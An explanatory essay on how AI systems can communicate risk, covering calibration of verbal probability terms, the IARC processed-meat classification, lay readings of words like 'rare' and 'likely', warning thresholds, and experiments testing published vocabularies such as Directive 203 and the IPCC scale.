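# How AI systems should state levels of risk to users

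## What must a statement of risk contain before it can be called calibrated?

Risk communication means telling people what harm may come to them, how probable it is and how bad it would be, so that they can decide what to do. Doctors and weather forecasters have long done this, and AI systems now do it too, because people ask chatbots whether a symptom is serious or an investment is safe. Chatbots mostly answer in words. Verbal probability terms, such as "rare", "unlikely" or "very likely", express a probability without giving a number, and different readers attach quite different numbers to them. Some professions have therefore published a defined vocabulary, which ties each term to a numerical range or another measurable criterion. Whether an AI system could keep to such a vocabulary depends first on what a statement of risk must contain.

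Suppose a user asks an AI system whether it is safe to take two medicines together, and the system replies "that can be risky". The main problem with this reply is that it is hard to prove wrong. "Can" fits any frequency above zero, and "risky" fits a mild rash as well as a fatal bleed. The user does not learn which harm to look out for, who tends to suffer it or how soon, how good the evidence is, or whether she should avoid taking the medicines together.

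### The parts of a risk statement

Say the medicines are a blood thinner and an anti-inflammatory painkiller. A fuller reply might tell her that of every 1,000 people of about her age who take both for a month, some 30 more will have a stomach bleed than if they had taken the blood thinner alone. It might add that most of these bleeds mean a hospital stay and a few are fatal, that the figure rests on several large studies with few patients over 80, and that a pharmacist can suggest a different painkiller. (The numbers are invented.)

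She now has a named harm and a likelihood, 3%. Likelihood here means the probability that a stated harm happens to a stated group within a stated time, and the figure means almost nothing without the group and the time. A 3% chance per month is a much greater danger than a 3% chance over a lifetime, and a figure for 70-year-olds may be badly wrong for someone of 25. Statisticians call the set of cases used to calculate a probability its reference class.

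Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. A hospital stay is equally severe whether its likelihood is 0.003% or 3%. Confidence in the estimate is how well the evidence supports the likelihood figure, however high or low that figure is. A study with 5 bleeds among 100 patients and a study with 500 among 10,000 both give 5%, but the small study is compatible with a true figure from about 2% to 11%, and the large one with a figure from 4.6% to 5.4%. What to do comes last, because it depends on all the other parts and on how much of a burden the precaution would be for this user, which the system may not know.

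Replacing "risky" with a number would not supply everything else a statement of risk needs. *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, by Cen, Siderius and colleagues, gives the example of a weather app that shows a 20 percent chance of rain in Boston today. It lists five things a user might take this to mean: rain for a fifth of the day, rain on 20 of 100 days with the same conditions, two in ten meteorologists expecting rain, certain rain over a fifth of the area, or certain rain, with the number describing how heavy it will be. The count over 100 similar days is a likelihood, agreement among meteorologists is closer to confidence in the estimate, and heaviness is severity, so a reader may not know which of these a bare percentage describes.

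In a hypothetical case from the same authors, a hiring tool gives an applicant a 20 percent chance of succeeding in a job. She studied chemistry, and the only other chemistry graduate the company ever employed did poorly. Whether that should count against her is a question about the reference class, and she cannot tell from the score alone how the designers answered it.

### Calibration as a count

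A term is calibrated when the events a speaker applies it to happen as often as its definition specifies. Suppose a vocabulary defines "unlikely" as 10% to 30%, and an AI system has applied the word to 200 possible harms. The term is calibrated if between 20 and 60 of them happened. If only 6 did (3%), users who relied on the definition expected harm at least three times as often as it occurred. If 90 did (45%), harm occurred at least 1.5 times as often as they expected.

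A count slightly outside the range does not prove that the word was miscalibrated. With a true probability of 10%, chance alone will give anything from roughly 12 to 28 events in 200, so a count of 17 could easily be chance. The total can also look right when the word was wrong in every case. If 100 of the 200 events had a likelihood of 1% and the other 100 a likelihood of 37%, about 38 would happen, which is within the range even though neither likelihood is. A proper test of each term therefore has to group the cases by kind before relying on the average.

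A statement of risk can be checked for calibration only if it names an event definite enough that a stranger could say whether it happened. It must also specify the group and the time window, and use a likelihood term with a published range. "That can be risky" meets none of these conditions, so it is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. A calibrated statement does not have to include severity, confidence in the estimate or advice. A system could use "unlikely" with perfect calibration without telling users whether the unlikely event was a rash or a death, so users need more from a reply than calibration.

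Researchers do not all use "calibrated" in this sense. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, count a language model as well calibrated when it picks stronger words for higher probabilities and weaker words for lower ones. This tests only the order of the terms, so a model whose terms all sat ten percentage points too high would pass and still fail to match published ranges.

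### Hazard and risk: the case of processed meat

The word "can" in the reply about the medicines describes a capacity, which the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer research body, distinguishes from a probability. The preamble to its *Monographs* (IARC, 2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent that is capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure to the hazard. Patrick and Johnson (2019) point out in *Bacon, sandwich ham and salami* that banana skins and cars both definitely cause accidents, so a system that grades only hazards would put them in the same category.

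In October 2015, IARC placed processed meat in Group 1, the class for agents with sufficient evidence that they cause cancer in humans, which already included tobacco smoking and asbestos. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) explains that the grouping is based on the strength of the evidence, not on how likely cancer is at a given level of exposure. Days before the announcement, a Telegraph headline called bacon, ham and sausages "as big a cancer threat as smoking". StatsChat's *Bacon vs cigarettes* (2015) attributed the headline to a common misunderstanding of the IARC grades.

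Smoking carries a much larger risk than eating processed meat. *Communicating Risk Regarding Food Consumption* (Zec, Minto and colleagues, 2019) compares IARC's estimate for processed meat, a relative risk of 1.18 for colorectal cancer per 50 grams eaten daily, with a relative risk of 45.6 for squamous cell cancer in men who smoke. The Nutrition Source's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic* attributes a little over 34,000 deaths a year worldwide to high processed meat intake and a million to tobacco smoke.

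A relative figure such as 18% does not give a likelihood unless the starting risk is also stated. Patrick and Johnson give the starting risk for a British study of half a million adults. Over almost seven years, 45 of every 10,000 people who ate under 11 grams of red and processed meat a day got bowel cancer, and eating 79 grams a day added 14 cases per 10,000. This statement includes an event, a group, a time period and a count. The label "Group 1" was not meant to include any of these, and it doesn't.

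The number of people who misread the classification is less certain than retellings suggest. A WHO spokesman told The Irish Times that the message had been "misinterpreted", according to The National Provisioner, a meat-trade magazine. Zec and colleagues infer from the headlines that consumers probably heard "as dangerous as smoking", but they did not ask any consumers. Sandman (2016), in *Processed Meats, Cancer, and Risk Communication*, reviewed the coverage and found no story that got the key facts flatly wrong; most of the longer ones explained that cigarettes were far worse. He still thinks the overall impression was misleading, and he blames IARC's press release. It gave the 18% increase in risk without the absolute change, which for an American is a rise in the lifetime risk of colorectal cancer from about 4.5% to 5.3%. The release, as reproduced by UICC, an international cancer organisation,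 did quote an IARC official who called the individual risk small. The case is therefore good evidence that a grade of evidence is easily misread as a grade of danger, but weaker evidence of how many readers made that mistake.

IARC's own language may not have helped. The title of its *Monographs* referred to the evaluation of "carcinogenic risks" until 2019, when the agency changed this to the identification of "carcinogenic hazards".

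### How likely the harm is, and how sure the model is

Sandman distinguishes two questions, "How bad is it?" and "How sure are you?", and an AI system's answers can blur them just as a press release can. A language model can state its confidence in an answer, meaning the probability that the answer is right. When the answer is itself a likelihood, the model is reporting how confident it is in that estimate.

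For two medicines that doctors have prescribed together for decades, a model might have 97% confidence that the likelihood of a serious reaction is below 0.01% a year, or 1 in 10,000 patients. The remaining 3% is the chance that the model has the figure wrong. A user who mistook it for her chance of a serious reaction would overestimate the danger by a factor of at least 300. With a newly licensed drug, the model might put the likelihood of harm at 20%, based on one small trial, but have very little confidence in that figure.

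Ordinary English makes it easy to confuse how likely a harm is with how certain the estimate is. "This is probably risky" may mean that harm is probable, or that there seems to be some risk but the estimate is uncertain. A reply needs separate expressions for the two.

A statement of risk also needs its second expression, the stated confidence, to carry some information, which is doubtful at present. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Harsha and colleagues in which language models rated their confidence in their own explanations. The ratings averaged 94% whatever the quality of the explanation. Those models are old now, and the experiment concerned explanations rather than medical risks, so the figure can't be applied to current assistants. But the experiment shows that stated confidence can be nearly constant, in which case users can't use it to judge which answers to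 trust.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Whether 3% is a lot depends on what the user can do about it. Let a precaution cost C, let the harm cost L, and let p be the likelihood of the harm without the precaution. If she does nothing, her expected loss (the average over many such cases) is p × L. If she takes the precaution, and it prevents the whole loss, she pays C for certain. The precaution is therefore the cheaper course when C < p × L, or

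p > C/L.

The warning threshold is the ratio C/L, where C is the cost of responding to a warning and L is the loss a response would prevent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, so C is $60. Three sheep worth $200 each are at risk, so L is $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as nine in ten of his warnings might be false alarms.

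For the two medicines, if the bother of changing painkillers counts as 20 and the harm of a stomach bleed as 1,000, in whatever unit the user likes, the threshold is 20/1,000, or 2%. At a likelihood of 3%, the expected loss is 30, more than the 20 for changing, so she should change. At 0.5% it is only 5, so she should not. If changing prevented only half of the extra bleeds, the threshold would double to 4%, and a likelihood of 3% would no longer justify the change.

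A statement causes over-alarm when it makes its reader think a risk is larger than the evidence supports, and under-alarm when it makes her think the risk is smaller. Either error changes what she does only if it moves her estimate across the threshold. Suppose the evidence supports 0.5% and she takes "risky" to mean 10%. She changes painkillers, spending 20 to avoid an expected loss of 5. If the evidence supports 3% and a soothing reply leaves her thinking 1%, she doesn't change, which saves her 20 but leaves her with an expected loss of 30. If she took the 3% for 15%, that would also be over-alarm, but she would have changed painkillers anyway, so the only harm would be the fright.

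Because the threshold is so low, over-alarm can waste at most 20 on any one decision, while under-alarm can lose up to 980 when the harm is almost certain. That is a reasonable argument for warning early, but it doesn't justify exaggerating the risk, since a reply can recommend the change of painkiller and still put the likelihood at 3%. A warning also isn't over-alarm just because no harm followed, since a 3% risk leads to no harm 97 times in 100.

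People tire of warnings, and Roulston and Smith work out what follows if they do. In their simplest version, the share of people who obey a warning equals the probability at which the forecaster starts issuing it, and forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The best threshold then rises to about 58% for a precaution that costs very little compared with the loss it prevents. Their formula gives nearly the same answer when the precaution costs 2% of that loss. The assumption about obedience is severe, and they concede that little is known about how obedience varies with false alarms. For rare events and very impatient users, raising the threshold saved less than 5% in their model.

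They prefer that the forecaster give the probability and leave the decision to the person who bears the costs. A forecaster who gives only a warning has already guessed at those costs. If the user in the example reacts badly to the other painkillers, switching might cost her 200 instead of 20. Her threshold would then be 20%, so the same 3% risk would not justify switching.

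## What do people hear when they are told a risk is rare, possible or likely?

A user who is given a percentage can compare it with her own warning threshold. If she is told "rare" or "unlikely" instead, she first has to guess what likelihood the speaker meant, usually without a definition. Researchers have asked people to put numbers on such words since at least 1967. The average answers are fairly orderly, but individual answers differ greatly.

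### Measuring a word

In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989) used three methods to study how people interpret 18 expressions, including "likely". They asked for the one number that best matched an expression, the whole range of numbers it could cover, and the words that would suit a given number, such as 70%. All three methods gave much the same result. "Probable" and "likely" were interchangeable, and people placed "unlikely" further from 50% than "likely".

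*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected average values for 52 expressions of probability from 20 studies. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions the averages differed only modestly between studies, and Mosteller and Youtz thought people might be able to agree on a standard list of meanings. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, 1986) had already reported that physicians, medical students and other professionals gave almost the same median values for 12 expressions. But when Kong and colleagues compared their averages for seven of these expressions with those from an earlier study, the order was the same but the numbers differed.

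Mosteller and Youtz also give a rule of thumb that adding "very" roughly halves a word's distance from the nearer end of the scale. If "likely" means 72%, it is 28 points short of certainty, so "very likely" should be 14 points short, at 86%. Even words that sound absolute did not average 0% or 100%. "Always" averaged 98% and "certain" 95%, while "never" and "impossible" both averaged 1%.

"Possible" was an exception to the general agreement because it had "distinctly different meanings for different people", as Mosteller and Youtz put it. This is probably because English speakers use the word in two ways. In the strict sense, even a one-in-a-million event is possible, so readers who take the word that way will answer near 0%. In everyday talk, people often say "it's possible" when they can't tell which way something will go, and readers who hear that meaning will answer near 50%. An average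 of both groups' answers doesn't describe either group very well. Some people also answer 50% in surveys when they have no idea, which researchers call the fifty-fifty blip. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found more of it when they gave people words than when they gave them numbers.

### What the averages leave out

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) provides the fullest set of figures for health risks. It reviews 33 English-language studies of lay people and pools the numbers they gave for each term that at least three studies had tested.

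| Term | Average reading | 95% interval for the average | Lowest and highest study average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10.0% | 8.0–12.0% | 7–21% |
| Uncommon | 17.6% | 13.2–22.1% | 13–23% |
| Unlikely | 17.7% | 14.9–20.6% | 13–27% |
| Possible | 43.3% | 36.7–49.9% | 37–62% |
| Common | 58.7% | 50.4–67.1% | 34–71% |
| Likely | 71.9% | 69.9–73.8% | 66–94% |
| Very likely | 84.3% | 79.4–89.2% | 75–93% |

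People take "very likely" to mean close to the 86% that the rule of thumb predicts. For "very common", the rule predicts about 79%, but the pooled average was 60.1%, barely above plain "common". This may be noise, because only three studies tested "very common" and their averages ranged from 39% to 72%. Still, a designer who adds "very" to strengthen a warning can't count on readers to read it as a higher risk.

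The interval of 8% to 12% for "rare" shows where the average reading probably lies. It does not show where readers lie. Individual answers for "rare" ran from 0 to 80%, and for "common" from 10% to 100%, so one patient's "rare" can be well above another patient's "common". That is how Mosteller and Youtz could see modest variation while Andreadis and colleagues call the readings extremely variable: averages can agree when people don't. (For "common", even the averages disagreed.)

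These extremes call for some caution, because only four studies reported individual ranges and a single confused respondent can stretch a range. A respondent may also understand "rare" but give an odd number because they are bad with percentages.

Standard deviations are harder to dismiss, because one odd answer hardly changes them. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked 810 French adults how well each value from 10% to 100% fitted a doctor's "possibly". The best-fitting values had a standard deviation of 32 to 33 percentage points, compared with about 29 if answers had been spread evenly over the ten values. The larger figure means that many answers were clustered towards the two ends, as one would expect if people were using the word in different senses.

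The user in the earlier example takes a blood thinner, and her warning threshold for changing her painkiller is 2%. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.1% likelihood of a stomach bleed and an AI system calls it "rare". If she takes the word to mean 10%, as the average person does, she changes painkillers and accepts a loss of 20 to avoid an expected loss of 1, which is over-alarm. Now suppose the evidence supports 3% and the system still says "rare". If she is one of the people who hear "practically never", she keeps taking both medicines and carries an expected loss of 30, which is under-alarm. The system can't fix both errors with a slightly stronger or weaker word, because both kinds of reader will see whichever word it chooses.

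For drug side effects, over-alarm looks like the commoner error. European labelling guidelines reserve "rare" for likelihoods between 0.01% and 0.1%, so the average lay reading is at least a hundred times too high. (Chatbots' own readings were also closer to lay readings than to the guidelines, as Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) found in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*.)

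Part of that hundredfold gap may come from the response scale. Very few people answering on a scale from 0 to 100 will think to write 0.05. Andreadis and colleagues left one study out of their averages because it had offered women in follow-up for breast cancer a choice of fixed categories, from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 10,000. In that study, 58% of the women chose 1 in 10,000 for "rare". They had no option above 1 in 100, so we can't tell whether they would have avoided 10%, but the result suggests that people's sense of "rare" can shift with the numbers they are offered. The 10% average is therefore good evidence that patients don't know the European definition, but weaker evidence that they believe one patient in ten will have a "rare" side effect.

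### Severity, base rates and tact

The same reader can also take the same word to mean different probabilities, depending on the harm. In an experiment by Weber and Hilton (1990), people read a doctor's probability word and estimated the number the doctor had in mind. Their estimates depended on how bad the condition was. Weber and Hilton suggested a "worry effect", in which a severe outcome draws the reader's attention to the higher probabilities the word could cover.

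Severe and mild illnesses also differ in how common they are, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. Harris and Corner (2011) avoided this problem by changing only the consequences of an event. They described a rise in sea level as "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". In one version it would make an island disappear, and in the other high cliffs protected the island. Readers took the phrase to mean a higher probability when the island would disappear. One explanation is that people raise their estimates when an underestimate would be the worse mistake.

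A reader should act on a more severe harm at a lower probability. But if the severity also makes her interpret the stated likelihood as higher, she counts severity twice and becomes more alarmed than she should be.

Severity does not always raise people's estimates, though. In the pooled figures from Andreadis and colleagues, people put the chance of a "rare" event at 10.1% when it was severe and 14.1% when it was mild. For "common" events, the figures were 43.1% and 50.5%. The differences are modest and each figure rests on only three studies, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if worry raised the estimates. People may assume that drugs with frequent severe side effects don't stay on sale, and so lower their estimates. If so, their beliefs about how often such harms happen lowered the estimates in these studies more than worry raised them.

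An event's base rate, or how often it happens in general, affects both the words people choose to describe its risk and the number they remember. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes an experiment about a traveller's risk of malaria. Some subjects believed the trip was to Calcutta, and others believed it was to Honolulu. The Calcutta group tended to choose phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", while the Honolulu group tended to choose phrases such as "quite unlikely". When later asked for the numerical probability, the Calcutta group also remembered a higher number.

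Base rates can lead a listener to overestimate or underestimate a risk. If a speaker has already taken the destination into account when he says "unlikely", and the listener adjusts for it again, she will think the risk is larger than it is in Calcutta and smaller than it is in Honolulu. Her idea of the base rate may also be wrong. Someone who has just read about a plane crash will probably take "a slight chance of an accident" to mean more danger than the speaker intended, and someone who has never heard of a drug interaction may take a warning about it to mean less.

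Bonnefon and Villejoubert proposed instead that the severity effect occurs because listeners suspect the speaker of being tactful. "You may have misread the question" often means "you misread the question", and a doctor who says "possibly" may be softening news that she is quite sure of. The 810 adults in their experiment imagined their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and saying the same about deafness. About 4% of the French population developed each condition in a year, so the base rates matched. The probability that participants thought best fit "possibly" averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness.

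The participants then said why they thought the doctor had used the word "possibly". 60% thought she was being tactful about deafness, but only 17% thought so about insomnia. Those who thought she was being tactful took "possibly" to mean a 71% chance of insomnia and a 74% chance of deafness, while those who thought she was really uncertain took it to mean 57% and 55%. Among the 295 people who thought she was uncertain in both cases, the effect of severity disappeared, with estimates of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

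Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked people about tact after they had given their numbers, so someone who had just put the chance of deafness at 80% may have cited tact to explain her own answer. Tact also can't easily account for the result with the disappearing island, where there was no patient whose feelings needed sparing. It is probably one of several causes of the severity effect.

Patients may be too alarmed if they think a doctor who says "possibly" is being tactful, when the doctor is only expressing uncertainty. If the doctor really is softening bad news and the patient takes the word at face value, the patient won't be alarmed enough. Andreadis and colleagues cite research in which polite speakers generally conveyed smaller risks than less polite ones. The speaker in the French experiment was a family doctor, so the experiment can't show whether users would also suspect a chatbot of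 softening bad news.

### "Unlikely" and "a small possibility"

Two phrases can express the same likelihood but make readers think about different things. The psychologists Teigen and Brun developed this idea in the 1990s and called the difference directionality. A positive phrase such as "there is a chance" makes readers think about the event happening, while a negative phrase such as "it is unlikely" makes them think about it not happening. A simple way to tell whether a phrase is positive or negative is to ask people to finish a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because ...".

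Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, asked 301 people in the UK to complete a sentence that described a flood as either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". People took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities, 19% and 15% on average. But 91% of those who read "unlikely" completed the sentence with a reason against a flood, such as the distance from the river, compared with 21% of those who read "a small possibility". In a second experiment with 481 people, the figures were 97% and 20%, even though people gave "unlikely" a slightly higher probability.

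So "unlikely" may leave readers less alarmed than they should be, even when they have the likelihood about right. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players who heard that a landslide was "unlikely" evacuated less often than players who heard that it had "a small probability". Their own evidence on worry is mixed. In an experiment with 802 people, those who read that warming of 3 °C was "unlikely" were as concerned as those who read that it had "a small probability". In a later experiment with 873 people, the positive wording did raise concern about rising temperatures. The wording has a large and reliable effect on what readers think about, but its effect on what they feel or do is less certain.

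The wording also changed how well supported the forecast seemed. Juanchich and colleagues asked people to imagine a scientist speaking in a round-table discussion. When she called a temperature rise "unlikely", 53% thought she was disagreeing with her colleagues, compared with 22% when she called it "a small possibility". People who read newspaper headlines about warming in Australia thought an "unlikely" forecast had less evidence behind it and that fewer scientists agreed with it. For a forecast of less rain in Africa, the difference in perceived agreement was much smaller, and the difference in perceived evidence was not statistically significant. The climate scale that prescribes "unlikely" for anything below 33% uses the word only for likelihood, but some readers evidently also take it to mean low confidence in the estimate.

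Readers in these experiments mostly thought about the event happening when they saw a plain range of 10–33%, as they did with a positive phrase. Numbers therefore also bias readers, but when a serious harm is unlikely, a bias towards thinking about the harm is arguably the better one.

### When 20% sounds low

Numbers can also leave people less worried than they should be. Calculators such as FRAX estimate the probability that a patient will break a bone from osteoporosis in the next ten years. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability* (Nguyen, 2026), patients often see a score of 20% or more as low or intermediate, though doctors regard it as high.

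The evidence for this is limited. Nguyen cites no study for that sentence. The same review reports that only about 30% of people who went on to have a fracture had thought their risk was elevated, but that figure describes how people saw their own risk and doesn't show that they misread a percentage.

Some patients who call a 20% risk of fracture low may understand the number but underestimate how serious a fracture can be. They can't learn from the percentage that 20% to 22% of people with a broken hip die within a year, or that more than half don't regain their earlier mobility in that time. A patient who pictures six weeks in plaster may reasonably consider a 20% risk over ten years low.

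The way patients describe a risk may also differ from how they would act on it. Nguyen describes an international project that asked patients how high their fracture risk would have to be for them to accept a prescription. Most named a figure at or below the level at which their national guidelines recommend treatment. The median was 10% among those with better numeracy and 5% among those with worse. Unless these patients were very unlike the ones who call 20% low, some people must consider 20% a low risk and still want treatment for it. Asking patients to label a number "low" or "high" is therefore a poor way to test whether they are alarmed enough. A doctor, or the designer of an AI system, would learn much more by asking what patients would do at that level of risk.

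### Do people want words?

Speakers often prefer to describe risk in words rather than numbers. A study that Mandel and Irwin cite found that the US National Weather Service used words for 99.9% of the probability forecasts in its tweets. In surveys mentioned by Andreadis and colleagues, only about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests, and family physicians used numbers or graphics to explain heart risk in only 27% of visits.

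Mandel and Irwin give three reasons why speakers describe risk in words instead of numbers. Words are easier to produce, speakers doubt that their audience can handle numbers, and a vague forecast is harder to prove wrong, which helps only the speaker.

Most people prefer to be told a risk in numbers, either alone or with words. Between 54% and 95% did in 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed. In the other two, small majorities preferred words, at 53% of parents asked about the care of newborn babies and 52% of women in follow-up for breast cancer. Andreadis and colleagues set aside one further survey, of cancer patients and survivors asked about prognosis, because people could choose more than one format. In that survey, 80% wanted a description in words and 53% wanted a figure. People seem to want a bare number less when the news may be very bad.

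The best argument for words is that many people misread numbers, but it isn't clear that words serve these people better. Nguyen lists some common errors, such as focusing on how many people were harmed and forgetting the total, or feeling that 10 in 100 is a different risk from 1 in 10. Mandel and Irwin note that people with low numeracy rely more on non-numerical cues and are more easily swayed by presentation. Severity, tact and directionality are all non-numerical cues.

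A better remedy may be to present the number differently. Nguyen recommends counts, such as telling a patient that 18 in every 100 women like her will break a bone within ten years. Such a count also gives the reference class and time window that a bare 18% lacks. Nguyen also recommends icon arrays, pictures of 100 figures with the affected ones coloured in, and reports that they help even people with very low numeracy.

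*Option talk and risk communication with people with limited health literacy* (Richter, Giroldi and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups in the Netherlands with general practitioners, communication experts and six people with limited health literacy. Doctors avoid giving such patients numbers, and some of the practitioners doubted that they could understand risk figures at all. Most of the six preferred counts and icon arrays, contrary to what the doctors assumed they would want, though they said that these could increase fear. The experts and patients also advised against using words alone. Six people are weak evidence about a population, and preferring a format is not the same as understanding it.

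Probability words have the advantage of conveying advice. Teigen and Brun point out that a speaker who calls success "possible" is encouraging you, while one who calls it "not certain" is advising caution. If she says "45%", you may not know what she wants you to conclude. This is a serious drawback of giving a worried user only a number. But advice hidden in a probability word, like a bare warning, rests on a guess about what is at stake for the listener. An AI system can instead give the likelihood as a count and put its advice in a separate sentence, so that a user with different stakes can disagree with the advice.

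## Does publishing a numerical definition make readers understand the words as intended?

Publishing numerical definitions of words such as "rare" and "likely" does little by itself to make readers agree on what they mean. In experiments, readers who could look up the definitions understood the words only slightly better than readers who had none. Readers did much better when the number appeared beside the word in the sentence. But that improvement seems to come almost entirely from the number, and with drug side effects, including the word can make readers' estimates worse.

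### Three published vocabularies

In 1951 an official US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, and he was surprised that a reader at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much less. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay Kent proposed fixed ranges, such as 75%, give or take about 12 points, for "probable". US analysts now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which contains a seven-step scale of the same kind.

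The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. The confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. They can therefore call an outcome unlikely and state high confidence in that finding. Directive 203 also separates the two, and prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence.

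European drug regulators use words to describe how often a side effect occurs among people who take a medicine. They have no scale for confidence in their frequency estimates, only the label "not known" for effects whose frequency nobody can estimate from the data.

Each column below runs from the lowest range to the highest, so terms in the same row don't correspond to each other.

| US intelligence (Directive 203) | IPCC likelihood scale | European side-effect terms |
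|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% | Very rare: under 0.01% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: under 10% | Rare: 0.01–0.1% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: under 33% | Uncommon: 0.1–1% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% | Common: 1–10% |
| Likely: 55–80% | More likely than not: over 50% | Very common: over 10% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Likely: over 66% | |
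| Almost certain: 95–99% | Very likely: over 90% | |
| | Virtually certain: over 99% | |

A harm with a 3% likelihood has "almost no chance" of happening on the intelligence scale, is "very unlikely" on the climate scale and is "common" on the medical scale. Each scale is acceptable in its own field, because a drug regulator has to distinguish harms that affect one patient in 100 from those that affect one in 10,000, while an intelligence analyst can seldom estimate likelihoods that precisely. But an AI system answers questions from all three fields, and its users don't apply a different set of definitions in each.

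### Most readers don't look the definition up

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested Directive 203 on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from real US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep getting worse, and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. A second could click a link to the full table of definitions, a third could see a phrase's numerical range by holding the mouse over it, and a fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

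The main measure was the overlap between a reader's range and the official one. If a reader thought "very unlikely" meant 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53%. Ranges that didn't meet got a negative score.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
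|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the mouse-over did so little partly because many people didn't use them. Only 47% of the people with the link clicked it, and those who did looked up about two of the eight sentences. About the same share said they had used the mouse-over, for four or five sentences each, even though the instructions had pointed it out. Even among people who used these aids at least once, the overlap was only 44% for the link and 49% for the mouse-over. A definition on an AI company's help page would be further from the answer than the link or the mouse-over was.

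Readers in the bracket group were asked what the writers meant, so a reader who saw "5–20%" could answer by copying it down. A high score is fair evidence that readers knew the intended range, but it doesn't show whether they would worry or act like people who believed it.

David Budescu and colleagues had earlier run the same kind of test on sentences from IPCC reports, with worse results. In one of their experiments, as Wintle and colleagues report it, readers' best estimates fell inside the official range 21% of the time with no definitions, 19% with a table to consult and 30% with the numbers in the sentence. On average, readers put "unlikely" at 44% and "likely" at 54%, only 10 percentage points apart. In another study, which Budescu and colleagues ran online, participants opened the table about one time in eight. Mandel and Irwin note that when the test was repeated in 24 countries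 and 17 languages, putting the numbers in the sentence again worked better.

It isn't obvious why readers did so much worse with the climate scale. Its ranges were no narrower, since the four tested average about 22 percentage points in width, compared with 20 in Directive 203. One possible reason is that the IPCC ranges are open at one end and overlap. "Likely" means anything over 66%, so it includes everything that is also "very likely", but a reader could reasonably assume that it stops at 90%. In an experiment by Harris and colleagues that Wintle and colleagues cite, readers came closer to the intended meaning of "unlikely" when they saw "0–33%" than when they saw "< 33%", so stating both ends of a range is an easy way to improve a definition. Budescu's group also found that readers' beliefs about climate change affected their answers. A person who thinks scientists exaggerate has a motive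 to read "very likely" as less than 90%, and publishing definitions doesn't remove that motive.

Training may not solve the problem either. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who had learned set numbers for set phrases. Their interpretations still varied as much as other people's when the context changed.

### Is the word still needed?

Readers in these experiments saw words alone or words with numbers, so the results can't show whether the word added anything to the number. Mandel and Irwin included a group that saw only numbers. Their 1,202 North American participants read a scenario about 1,000 displaced civilians, in which an analyst forecast how likely it was that half of them would survive, or that half would die. The forecast gave the likelihood as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), as the NATO range for that word (60–90% or 10–40%), or as both.

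When readers saw words alone, 40% of their best estimates fell inside the NATO range, compared with 69% when they saw numbers, with or without words.

Everyone saw the NATO scale just before reading the forecast, so the words-only group had every chance to apply it. Half of this group saw the scale without its numbers, as an ordered list of terms. Comparing the two halves is the most direct test of whether a published definition helps, and the numbers hardly helped. Readers who had seen the numbers had an average overlap of 40% with the official ranges, against 33% for those who had seen only the list. (This measure was more lenient than Wintle's and didn't penalise a reader for giving a narrow range inside the official one.) The difference in how close the two groups' best estimates were to the official meaning was not statistically significant. The typical answer for both "likely" and "unlikely"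 was about 50%.

The wording of the forecast may have contributed to that last result. The only quantity in "It is likely that half of these civilians will survive" is a half, so someone unsure what number to give for "likely" might well have moved the slider to 50. Wintle's control group never saw a definition, yet 59% of their best estimates were inside ranges that were mostly narrower than NATO's, so ordinary readers probably understand the words better than Mandel and Irwin's words-only group appears to. Wintle's participants had signed up to hear about a research project, though, and may have been more willing to think about the question than members of a paid panel.

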